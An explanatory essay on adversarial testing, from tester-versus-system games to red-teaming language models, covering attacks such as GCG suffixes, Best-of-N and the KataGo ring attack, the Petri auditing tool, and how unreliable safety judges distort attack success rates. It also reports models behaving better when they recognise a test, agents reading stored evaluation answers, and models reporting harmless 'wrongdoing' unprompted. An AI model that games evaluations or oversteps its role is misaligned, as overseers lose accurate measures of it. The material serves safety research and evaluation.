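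Their example is a printer that also scans. When it is idle, the tester can ask it to print or scan, and it may accept the second job before it has finished the first. In one possible test case, the tester asks for a print and then tries to ask for a scan. If the printed page comes out before the scan request gets through, the tester waits. The printer now has nothing left to do, so the test passes if it stays silent and fails if it produces another page or a scan.

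A test case is a strategy because it tells the tester what to do after each sequence of events. Van den Bos and Stoelinga prove an exact match between test cases and strategies that stop after finitely many moves and depend only on what the tester has observed. The second condition matters because a player in the abstract game could react to an output before the system produces it, while a real tester sees only the outputs already produced. Because of this match, any algorithm that computes such strategies can also generate tests.

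Van den Bos and Stoelinga treat correctness as a relation between two games, one built from the specification and the other from a model of the system. A system *conforms* to its specification if, after any sequence of events that the specification allows, it produces only outputs that the specification allows at that point. A printer that also sends faxes can conform, because the specification places no requirements on fax requests, which are outside the input domain. They show that a system conforms exactly when any set of event sequences it can force in its own game is one it could also force in the specification's game. A printer therefore conforms if it can force on a tester only what a correct printer could also force.

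The game built from the specification contains only correct outputs. The tester wins by reaching a state chosen because a fault might show up there, such as the one where both jobs are waiting. The test fails if the real printer does something the specification rules out, which cannot happen within the game.

When the printer has accepted a print request, the tester may try to send the scan request at the moment the printer is ready to deliver the page. Testers have made four different assumptions about what happens then, with different consequences for a tester who wants both jobs waiting at once:

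| Assumption | What happens when both are ready to act | Can the tester be sure of getting both jobs waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| Input-eager | The tester's input always goes first | Yes, at the first attempt |
| Output-eager | The system's output always goes first | No, it never happens |
| Non-deterministic | Either may go first, with no guarantee | No |
| Input-fair | The tester's input goes first after finitely many attempts | Yes, eventually |

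Van den Bos and Stoelinga prove that the pairing in the last column holds for any state the tester is trying to reach. A winning strategy exists under the input-eager assumption exactly when one exists under the input-fair assumption, and the same is true of the output-eager and non-deterministic assumptions. They don't call any assumption the best, because that depends on the machine. For example, the output-eager assumption would allow an MP3 player to keep playing songs while its owner pressed the quit button, but real MP3 players normally respond.

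This conflict never arises with a chatbot that waits for its turn, but it does when a user sends an AI agent a message to stop during a long task. The claim that "the agent can always be interrupted" has no definite meaning until someone says which of the four rows applies.

### Hostile, random or fair

A tester can interpret the printer's non-deterministic behaviour in three ways. On the *hostile* reading, the printer makes whichever choice is worst for the tester. On the *random* reading, it makes each choice with a fixed probability. On the *fair* reading, it may reject the tester's input many times but must eventually accept it.

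Let σ be a strategy for the tester and τ a complete set of choices by the printer. Let W(σ, τ) be 1 if the play reaches the tester's goal and 0 if it doesn't. The value of the game is the best result that the tester can secure:

hostile value = max over σ of [min over τ of W(σ, τ)]

random value = max over σ of [the average of W(σ, τ) when τ follows the fixed probabilities]

Another claim is that "the tester can get both jobs waiting at once". The tester asks for a print and then tries to send the scan request before the page comes out, starting again if the page comes out first. A hostile printer delivers the page first every time, so the hostile value is 0 and the claim is false. A random printer lets the request in first with probability r on each attempt, so the probability that the tester fails n times in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is above zero, this shrinks towards zero as n grows, so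 the random value is 1 and the claim is true.

*Play to Test* (Blass, Gurevich and colleagues, 2005) treats the system's choices as random and describes testing as "games against nature". It computes good strategies with standard methods for decisions under chance, such as value iteration, which repeatedly updates estimates of the chance of success from each state until they settle. For the printer, if each attempt succeeds with probability r and v is the chance of success with k attempts left, the chance with k + 1 attempts left is r + (1 − r)v. With r = 0.1, the chance of success is about 65% with ten attempts and about 99.5% with fifty.

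The fair reading leads to the same verdict on the original claim as the random one, but it doesn't specify how likely a given number of attempts is to work. A fair printer might not accept the scan request until the eleventh attempt, so a tester with ten attempts has no guarantee of success.

The random reading needs those numbers, and testers of ordinary software often don't have them. Sometimes they don't need them. In the printer example every r above zero gives the same value, so the tester needs to know only that the request has some chance of getting through. *Banach-Mazur Parity Games and Almost-sure Winning Strategies* (Oualhadj, Tible and Varacca, 2018) proves a much more general result of this kind, that under suitable conditions two ordinary players can replace the random one when the question is whether a player can win with probability 1. A language model's weights and sampling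 rule fix a probability for every reply to a given input, so the numbers do exist in that case and the random reading is literally correct about the sampling.

*Testing by Dualization* (Li, 2022) separates the freedom that a specification leaves to a system from the disturbance that the environment adds. Suppose a tester sends a web server a request to store a new value and, before any reply arrives, a request to read it. If the old value comes back, the server may still be correct, because the network may have delivered the requests in the opposite order. If the server had confirmed the new value before the tester sent the read request, returning the old value would be an error. A tester who attributes every unexpected response to the system will therefore mistake network effects for system errors.

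The hostile reading can mislead when applied to safety claims, because in the printer game "hostile" means hostile to the tester. Suppose a certain prompt draws a forbidden reply from an assistant once in 1,000 attempts. If every random choice goes against the tester, no strategy is sure to expose the fault, so the hostile value is 0. That result is pessimistic for the tester but makes the assistant look good. For the claim that the assistant never gives a forbidden reply, the worst case is that every random choice goes in the tester's favor. The claim is then false, because the forbidden reply is possible. A patient user would probably find it too, since 5,000 attempts would produce at least one forbidden reply about 99.3% of the time.

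### Does a trained model play?

The comparison with a game rests on several assumptions about the players, and some of them fit a trained model badly.

The tester sends inputs and the model returns outputs, much like moves in a game, but the model doesn't choose among strategies as a player would. It has exactly one reply to each input if it always takes its most likely continuation, and a fixed distribution over replies if it samples randomly. The hostile value is calculated over every strategy the other side could have used, which is right for a tester who must beat all possible models. Someone testing one particular model needs to beat only that one, and may succeed even when no single testing strategy would beat every model.

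Players also have opposing aims, and the usual training of a chess model doesn't give it the aim of hiding its illegal moves. Hintikka faced a similar objection. He described the player who chooses x as a hostile Nature that never presents the object one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this unconvincing, because Nature's motives are irrelevant to the game. The same reply applies to models. A claim about every x has to hold for the worst x, and a tester can work out what the worst x would do without assuming that anything chose it maliciously.

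Finally, players learn from losing. In Northeastern's version of the game with Alice's program, the programmers use what their rivals found to improve their software after each round. A model with frozen weights doesn't change between rounds, but its developer learns from them. Abdelmeged calls a program that plays on a person's behalf an *avatar*, and this is probably the best way to fit a trained model into the game, with the developer as the player and the model as the avatar. When the developer fixes a failure, the changed model is a new avatar.

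### When to assume the worst

In *Tester versus Bug*, Van den Bos and Stoelinga accept that treating the system as a hostile opponent makes winning strategies "too pessimistic", because a real system and its tester "have a less hostile relationship". This approach also leaves the tester without guidance when no winning strategy exists, although some ways of testing are still much better than others.

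Van den Bos and Stoelinga's later paper, *With a little help from your friends* (2023), offers a remedy by treating the system's behaviour as unknown instead of hostile. It lets the tester play a *Joker*, a move in which the tester also chooses the system's response. The best strategy needs the fewest Jokers. Getting both jobs waiting in the printer takes one Joker, which ensures that the scan request arrives before the page comes out. Real testers can't choose the system's response, so they make their own half of the move and hope for the response they need. In experiments on four classes of case studies, tests built this way reached their goals more often than random tests, and in fewer steps.

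Treating the generator as hostile is still right when the tester needs a guarantee. If a hospital must be able to interrupt an agent that controls a drug pump, an estimate that the stop command usually gets through first is not enough. It is also right when somebody else controls what the tester treats as chance. A burglar who can choose when to send a request will wait until it does the most harm, so an average over all moments will understate the risk.

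Treating a system's choices as an opponent's moves can also be right when there is no opponent. If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it, repeating the test will not expose the fault. A tester who assumed a fixed probability of failure would be badly misled, because they would take each clean run as further evidence that failures were rare.

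## How the opponent searches for a counterexample

The simplest opponent draws inputs at random from the domain. If the system fails on a fraction p of inputs, n independent draws all miss the failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, 10,000 draws miss every failure 99% of the time, and a tester needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Many faults are much more common than that, and random inputs find them. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) took 26,682 programs that AtCoder, a programming-contest site, had rejected, and measured how many of them different sets of tests caught. The site's own tests caught 93.6%, mainly because programs that were merely too slow don't count as caught. Coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files, wrote tests that caught between 91.9%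 and 93.2%. Random tests with the same limit of 50 inputs per problem caught about 83%. The agents' advantage came from the programs that fail only on unusual inputs.

Sometimes failing inputs are so rare that random generation will almost never find one. Some contest programs, for example, compare long strings by turning each one into a number, called a hash, and comparing the numbers. Such a program goes wrong only when two different strings share a hash. But if the programmer fixed the hashing formula in the code, anyone who reads the code can calculate two such strings. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacking agent a module for calculating them, and the agent broke every program of this kind that it attacked. These were only about 0.4% of the programs in the experiment, so the module hardly changed the overall results.

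### Turning the claim into a score

A guided search uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. Pass/fail results give it little information because they don't distinguish one passing input from another. The tester therefore turns the claim into a score that decreases as an input gets closer to violating the claim and is negative when the input violates it.

Suppose a learned controller steers an aircraft, and the claim is that it always keeps at least 5 nautical miles from another aircraft. An input x is an encounter, described by the starting positions, speeds and headings. If d(t) is the distance between the aircraft at time t in a simulation of x, the score is

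ρ(x) = (the smallest value of d(t)) − 5.

An encounter in which the aircraft come within 7.2 miles of each other scores 2.2, and one in which they come within 4.1 miles scores −0.9 and refutes the claim. If five random encounters score 31, 18, 12, 6.5 and 2.2, a judge that gives only verdicts reports five passes. The score also shows that the last encounter is the best place to look further. A basic guided search does this:

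1. Draw some inputs at random from the domain and compute the score of each.
2. If any score is negative, stop and report that input.
3. Otherwise keep the few inputs with the lowest scores.
4. Make new inputs by changing the kept ones slightly, and discard any that fall outside the domain.
5. Score the new inputs and return to step 2, unless the budget has run out.

The game in the previous section gives a rule for combining scores when claims are more complicated. The combined score is the minimum where the opponent chooses and the maximum where the defender chooses. For example, air traffic rules usually require aircraft to be at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If h is the horizontal distance in miles and v is the vertical distance in feet, the score at one moment is the larger of h/5 − 1 and v/1000 − 1. Aircraft that are 4 miles and 1,200 feet apart score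 0.2, which is safe, while aircraft that are 4 miles and 900 feet apart score −0.1, which breaks the rule. The opponent chooses the moment, so the score of the whole encounter is the smallest of these values over time. Dividing by 5 and 1,000 puts miles and feet on one scale. A different scaling would change which encounters the search tries first, but not which ones count as failures.

This kind of search can get stuck. Every small change to the encounter that scored 2.2 may raise its score, even though a quite different encounter, such as one aircraft slowly overtaking the other, would be a violation. When this happens, testers usually restart from new random inputs. When the budget runs out, the true minimum may be well below zero even if the lowest score found is positive.

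The search is much faster when the tester has the system's weights. An image classifier calculates its answer with smooth arithmetic, so the tester can work out how much a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower the score, and then change all the pixels at once in the harmful direction. Kohli and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly identified a photograph of a sloth with over 99% confidence. After a calculated change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier was over 99% confident that the photograph showed a race car. Text is harder to search this way because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount.

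### A lookahead opponent in chess

The rules of chess determine only whether a move is legal, so an opponent that needs a score must get it from another source. Balogh and Jelasity derived the score from the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next moves.

Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a sequence of moves s, M(b | s) the probability the model gives to move b, and m(s) the move it actually plays. The model is *sound* if m(s) is in W(s) for every legal sequence s that leaves at least one legal move. A sound model may not know every legal option. For example, it may never castle.

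The strongest opponent, which I will call the lookahead opponent, goes through every legal move a that white could make. For each one it finds the model's most probable illegal reply. It then plays

a* = the a in W(s) that maximises [the largest M(b | s, a) over all b not in W(s, a)].

This formula considers only the model's next reply, and it can miss an immediate win. Suppose that after one white move the model gives 60% to its most likely legal reply and 30% to an illegal one, while after another white move it gives 10% to its most likely legal reply and 25% to an illegal one. The formula selects the first move because 30% is more than 25%, but a model that always plays its most likely move then replies legally. The second move would have won at once, because the model's most likely reply to it is illegal. A signed score like the one for the aircraft, with the best legal probability minus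 the best illegal one, would have picked the second move.

Balogh and Jelasity compared this opponent with four others. One plays random legal moves. Another plays the legal move for white to which the model assigns the highest probability, and a third plays the one with the lowest, to lead the game into unfamiliar positions. The last attacks the model's internal representation of the board. It uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and picks the move that makes the probe's output least accurate.

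The 24 models combine six sets of games with four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games, and the other three contained games by people or chess engines. Every opponent played 1,000 games against each model, starting each game with ten moves from the model's training data. The table gives results for a model trained on ordinary next-move prediction with 16 million human games from the website Lichess. In the last column, the games began with 60 random legal moves instead.

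| Opponent's choice of move | Success after familiar openings | Success after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | 38–39% | 86.4% |
| The model's own favourite | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| Random | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| The model's least expected | about 7% | 37.4% |
| The one that most confuses the probe | about 6% | 24.5% |

Two theory-based opponents did worse than random play after familiar openings. The attack on the probe made its readings much worse, but about four in five of the illegal moves it drew from this model were illegal even on the board the probe decoded. The model's choice of move therefore seems to depend little on what the probe reads. A search can succeed in lowering its score and still provide no evidence about the claim if the score measures the wrong thing.

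The starting positions mattered as much as the opponent. In ordinary games, 99.85% of this model's moves were legal, and it looked fairly robust as long as the games began from familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it had learned to stay close to the sensible games in its training data rather than the rules in general.

Long games exposed a different fault. The model with the highest legal-move rate, 99.98%, was trained on the same human games to give every legal move equal probability. Random play beat it in 91.4% of games. The training data contained no game longer than 150 moves, and many models trained this way became extremely unreliable beyond that point, which test games from the same source could not have revealed.

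The success rates count two kinds of violation. Against the model that failed in 97% of its games, the lookahead opponent caused an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false signal that the game was over in 50.2%. For illegal moves alone, the relevant figure is 44.5%.

When the Lichess model in the table picked at random among its four most likely continuations, instead of always choosing the most likely one, lookahead succeeded in 65.4% of games and random play in 24.6%. Balogh and Jelasity also tried a variant that adds up the probabilities of all the illegal replies, which should work well against a model that picks at random. It succeeded more often than lookahead against the model with a fixed choice (48.1%) but less often against the one that picked at random (56.1%). One possible reason is that the model picks at random among pieces of a move, while the opponent calculates with whole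 moves.

Random play was enough to refute the soundness of all 24 models without the lookahead opponent, since it beat each one in at least 7.5% of games. Against the Lichess model, it would need about nine games on average to find a first violation, at well under a second per game. Lookahead took almost 29 seconds per game against one of the models trained on random games, but it gave a better measure of how unsound each model was. It would become necessary against a model that random play beat only once in a million games.

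### Opponents that learn where a system fails

The lookahead opponent follows the same formula in every game, but an opponent can also learn from its attempts. In 2018 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built one to test agents in simulated environments, and Kohli and colleagues describe the two resulting methods. The first is a guided search of the kind described above, with the agent's expected reward as the score. The second trains another network on records of earlier runs to predict how likely a given situation is to make the agent fail. Running this predictor takes much less computation than running the agent, so the opponent can screen a great many situations and run the agent only on those most likely to cause failure.

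An agent that rarely fails provides few failures to learn from, so Uesato's group trained the predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fail often. This works if the finished agent fails in similar situations. The predictor would miss a fault that appeared only late in training.

Another approach, which takes more computation, is to train an opponent to play whole games against the system. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues did this with KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. They kept KataGo fixed and trained an opponent to beat it, letting the opponent use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not a good Go player by ordinary standards. It led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, and KataGo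 did not react until it was too late. Human experts later learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

This refuted the claim that nobody can reliably beat KataGo, but not the claim that KataGo beats strong players who play normally, which was already better supported.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and others tested that defence, along with a different kind of network and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all of them, mostly with new versions of the ring attack. So when a developer reports that a known counterexample no longer works, the fault behind it may still be there.

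Learned opponents also tend to repeat themselves, as Perez and colleagues' trained question-writer did, because training rewards an attack that has worked before.

### Language models that stage a scene

There is no obvious way to measure how close a conversation is to failure, and some claims can only be tested in an elaborate situation. For example, to find out whether a model would deceive its employer, somebody has to invent an employer, a task and something worth hiding. A language model can invent these, but programs that alter existing prompts, like the word-swapping one that Moshood and colleagues used, cannot.

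Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool built on this idea. It uses three models: an auditor (the opponent), a target (the system under test), and a judge.

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation and of what to look for. In one example the target works as a financial adviser and comes across a notice that from tomorrow its instructions will favour high-risk investments for every client.
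2. The auditor sets the scene. It writes the target's instructions, invents tools and documents for it to use, and plays the user.
3. The auditor reads each reply and decides what to do next. It can continue, end the conversation, or roll it back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. The judge picks out and quotes the important passages of the transcript, and then scores it on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.
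5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revises the seed instructions.

Rolling back makes this a search, because the auditor can abandon an unsuccessful approach without losing the earlier conversation. Early auditors hardly used the feature. When the target refused something, they repeated much the same request or pressed harder, which usually led to more refusals. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks, and describes the result as improved but imperfect.

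Other weaknesses affect what a result means. Some auditors asked leading questions. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing unprompted, an auditor might ask whether any authorities ought to know, so the test measured whether the model takes hints. The auditors were also poor at devising strategies, so Petri works best with specific instructions from a person and is unlikely to find a behaviour that nobody thought of.

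The search also included few conversations testing any single behaviour. Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions and five auditor models, so each target went through 555 conversations, but only five for each seed instruction. Anthropic describes the scores as meaningful mainly in comparison with each other. It also expects some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores to slightly understate its bad behaviour, because the model may have recognised extreme scenes as tests.

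Petri seems most useful for suggesting more precise claims. Its transcripts showed models trying to report supposed wrongdoing in the fictional companies where they worked. The researchers read one model's transcripts, identified four factors that might influence whether models report, and tested each in controlled experiments. In some scenes the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, and models sometimes reported it anyway. That suggests they were responding partly to narrative patterns in the story.

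### Can a model find the input that breaks a program?

An auditor's quality is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many faults the target has. It is easier to measure on computer programs known to be faulty, because running a program settles whether an input exposes its fault.

For example, suppose a program is meant to choose the most valuable load for a van that carries 10 kg, and it always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram that still fits. It fails when given one 6 kg item worth $9 and two 5 kg items worth $7 each. The program takes the 6 kg item, at $1.50 per kilogram, and has no room for another. The best load is the two 5 kg items, worth $14 together. An opponent has to understand what the program does wrong to construct this input.

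In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 173 wrong programs that other models had written. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The models knew that the program was wrong and had to write a test that exposed the fault, including the correct output. They succeeded 61% of the time on average, ranging from 26% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6. When they first had to judge whether the program was wrong, the average fell to 50%.

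The models produced a valid input 86% of the time. They mainly struggled to work out where the fault might be. A model's ability to write programs only roughly predicted its ability to break them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the underlying problems and exposed 69% of the faults, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 solved 74% and exposed 80%.

Shi and colleagues use an agent as the opponent. It reads the program under attack, runs it on small inputs to check suspected bugs, and can revise a failed attack over several rounds. The targets were incorrect programs that had passed a weaker set of tests. The agent broke 65% of them with DeepSeek V3.2 as the underlying model and 51% with GPT-5 mini. These rates are not comparable with those of Bansal and colleagues, because the programs were different.

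When DeepSeek V3.2 ran without its reasoning mode, its success rate dropped from 65% to 24%. GPT-5 mini's success rate fell by only about five percentage points when it could not revise failed attacks. In this experiment, reasoning before the first attempt mattered far more than having further attempts, which is some evidence against judging an opponent by the number of inputs it tried.

### Models that write the property as well

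In all these experiments, someone had already decided what counted as a failure. Language models can also make that decision by writing whole property-based tests.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried this on ten pieces of ordinary software, including databases, compilers and the engines that run language models. They mainly used Agentic-PBT, which directs a coding agent to read a feature's documentation and code, propose properties, and write and run the tests. If a test fails, the agent decides whether the program or the test is at fault, and revises the test if it decides the test is wrong.

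One of the programs was cronie, which runs jobs at set times. According to its manual, */2 in the day-of-week field means every second day from Sunday, so such a job never runs on a Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual and compared it with cronie's output on generated schedules. For a period that began on a Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday as a run time. The agent had written both the schedules and the model used to check the output, so a mistake in the model would have looked like a fault in cronie.

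Mistakes of this kind were common. Naziri and colleagues drew 30 failures at random and found that only nine exposed real faults, close to the one-third share that Claessen and Hughes saw with QuickCheck. So the raw output of such a search is a list of possible faults. A model filtered the failures, and then the researchers read and reproduced each remaining one before reporting it.

They reported 180 faults, of which the maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet settled 68 at the time of writing. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed faults. The other 65 were new, and the maintainers had fixed 23 of them. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught errors or programs that hung. The rest were wrong results, which a search that only watches for crashes would have missed.

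The agent could also lose a fault it had found. While testing one function in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, it reported a failure for a certain type of input, but its final test no longer generated inputs of that type. Anyone who kept only the test would have concluded that the function was fine.

It is unclear how well this would carry over from ordinary software to a learned system. The property was stated in documentation for 78% of the tests, and no manual gives the right chatbot output for each input. But 21% of the tests compared two runs whose inputs differed in a known way, which doesn't require such a manual. One checked that a language model's response did not depend on which other requests the engine was handling. A tester could similarly check that a model gives the same answer to a question and to a faithful rewording of it, although someone would still have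 to decide whether the rewording was faithful.

### What each search needs, costs and misses

The methods differ most in how much access to the model they need. The lookahead opponent needs the model's probabilities for every possible reply, so an outside tester who sees only text can't run it.

| Search | What it must know | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random generation | How to draw inputs from the domain | Lowest per input | Rare failures |
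| Guided search | A score that falls as failure gets nearer | A run of the system for every score | Failures far from where it started, or unrelated to the score |
| Lookahead | The system's probabilities, and the rules | A model call for each candidate move | Failures that need several moves of preparation |
| Learned opponent | Records of failures, or a great many games | Training, then cheap to use | Anything beyond the first attack that works well |
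| Staged scenes | What behaviour to look for | Several models, and people to read transcripts | Behaviour that nobody described, or that appears only outside tests |
| Model-written properties | Documentation or code | About $2.20 per feature in the largest comparison, plus checking | Behaviour that the documents omit or the output doesn't show |

Access to the programs being tested does not always help as much as one would expect. The agents in the AtCoder experiment saw only the statement of each problem and one correct solution, never the programs they were testing. Xie and colleagues also ran these agents' tests on 20,375 programs that the site had accepted as correct, and each of the five agents' tests showed that between 514 and 597 of them were wrong.

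Together the five agents exposed 906, so even the best one missed about a third of what the group found. In Naziri and colleagues' comparison on the compilers GCC and Clang, two older tools that try to crash compilers, MetaMut and GrayC, found 23 and 4 crashes respectively. Agentic-PBT also found 4, none of which either of the other tools had found. A tester with time left would probably learn more from a different kind of opponent than from running the same one for longer.

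## When a failed test is a real counterexample

A search ends with a list of reported failures, and many entries on such lists are wrong, like all but 19 of the 312 that Moshood and colleagues checked. To get from one report to the conclusion that a claim is false, a tester usually relies on four assumptions:

1. The input lies in the claim's domain.
2. The test set-up worked, so the recorded output is what the system under test returned for that input.
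3. The judge was right that the output violates the property.
4. The failure can be reproduced.

A claim about every input in a domain is false if the first three conditions hold. A forbidden reply that a model gave once still happened, even if no one can reproduce it. Reproducing the failure still helps check the set-up, because a failure that never recurs may have come from a corrupted log or a different model behind the same name.

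If the claim is true, the input is in the domain, the set-up worked and the judge is reliable, the judge will report a pass. If it reports a failure, at least one of these conditions is false, but logic alone does not determine which. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made this point about physics early in the twentieth century. He wrote that a failed prediction reveals at least one error among the propositions used to make it, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, and philosophers call the result the Duhem–Quine thesis.

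After a failed prediction, astronomers have sometimes kept the theory and rejected another assumption instead, with both good and bad results. When Newton's mechanics predicted the wrong orbit for Uranus, they kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. No such planet exists, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the discrepancy.

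A developer who dislikes a test result can therefore always blame something other than the model. But Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that not every logically possible way of saving a hypothesis is reasonable. This objection is especially strong in software testing, where people can often check the assumptions one at a time. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess experiments, a short program could check that the opponent's moves were legal and the model's reply was illegal, and anyone with the weights could run the game again, so it would be unreasonable to blame anything but the model. Ruling out other explanations takes more work with a chatbot.

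### The input and the set-up

An attacker rewarded for failures will find inputs that aren't valid tests of the claim. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that learns to steer conversations towards forbidden help, for example by turning a chat about debugging into a request for malware. The researchers added two filters to exclude invalid inputs. One rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation, which checks that the input lies in the domain. The other rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The reply to such an attack gives the user no new information, so it doesn't show that the model gives harmful help.

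Set-up errors can create failures or hide them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early runs in which the agents under test looked better than they were because they found the answers in a workspace that stored the results of previous evaluations. A length limit could instead create a failure by cutting off a reply just before the model adds the warning that the claim requires.

### What a judge's errors do to the count

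Suppose a search generates 10,000 inputs, and the system fails on 0.1% of them. The judge catches every real failure, but it also wrongly flags 2% of good outputs. It therefore flags all 10 real failures and about 200 of the 9,990 good outputs, so fewer than 5% of the flagged outputs are real failures.

More generally, let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The judge's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are real failures, is

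ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If the system failed on 5% of inputs instead of 0.1%, the same judge's precision would be about 72%. So a flag is weaker evidence of a real failure when the system fails less often. If the system never failed, this judge would still flag about 200 outputs, and anyone who counted every flag as a failure would report an attack success rate of 2%.

A judge with this error rate is still useful because it reduces the number of outputs a person has to read from 10,000 to 210.

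The 2% figure is realistic. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared eight automated judges on the same outputs. One judge, Llama Guard 3, is a model trained to detect unsafe text. It wrongly flagged 20 of 992 harmless replies.

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, of which 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that did the judging.

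The researchers sent 520 harmful requests to each of two small open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters to each request to make the model more likely to agree. The first author read all 1,040 replies and counted 48 real successes. The table compares this count with the judges' verdicts, and its last column is calculated from the researchers' counts.

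| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | Harmless replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 22% |
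| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 67% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 76% |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 63% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 83% |

The success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 2 fails more than twice as often as Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but less than half as often according to OpenAI Moderation. The human labels show little difference between the two models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 real failures, and 14 of the 16 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's replies, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. It looks only at the reply, so it can flag a refusal that mentions bombs.

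After Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the gap measured with the HarmBench classifier was no longer statistically significant. But a researcher who used only that classifier would have had no reason to correct, and would probably have reported Llama 2 as the weaker model.

A judge can also get the overall rate right while misjudging individual replies. The GPT-4o judge that used a scale without criteria flagged 48 replies, as many as the human reader did, but 16 of them were harmless. This judge would satisfy someone who wanted only the overall rate, but a third of its flagged replies would be false counterexamples.

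Some of these disagreements are about what the claim means. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge that gave yes-or-no answers with criteria treated it as a parody. The human reader counted steps towards a weapon as harmful even if they would not work, but counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm. Someone with a different rule could reasonably label the pirate story differently, so there is no definite answer to whether a judge was right unless the claim settles such cases.

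The choice of cutoff can change the result. The GPT-4o judge without criteria scored replies from 1 to 5, and Wan and colleagues counted 3 or more as a success, which gave an overall success rate of 4.6%. Counting only scores of 5, as some published work does, gave 1.3%.

In Wan and colleagues' study, one person supplied all the human labels, under a rule written after a trial round, and the paper treats these labels as a reference point, not as the truth. The study used two old models, English requests from a single collection, and a version of GCG that needs less compute than the original. With only 48 real successes, a few changed labels would noticeably move the precision figures. The study also left out the list of hazard categories in Llama Guard 3's official instructions, so Llama Guard 3 might do better in normal use. The results are good evidence that the choice of judge can change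 a conclusion, but not that these judges have the same error rates elsewhere.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

The calculations so far assumed that the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the judge. But a guided search keeps inputs that score well, and an input can score well either because the system failed or because the judge made a mistake. The score doesn't distinguish these cases.

Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, and the judge wrongly flags one reply in 1,000. An attack tries up to 10,000 variations of each request and counts a success as soon as the judge flags a reply. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge flags none of the 10,000 replies is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. The measured attack success rate would be almost 100%, and every success would be a judge error.

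Best-of-N, a real attack of this kind, makes random changes to the characters in a request and keeps the reply that the judge scores as most harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared it with four other attacks on open models, using 6,642 human-labelled replies. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack's outputs. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first, because one flag from Best-of-N is weak evidence that the model failed.

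The title refers to the finding that four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than chance. People labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already scored as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The judges would be more accurate across all replies, but the difficult replies tested here are the kind that an adversarial search finds.

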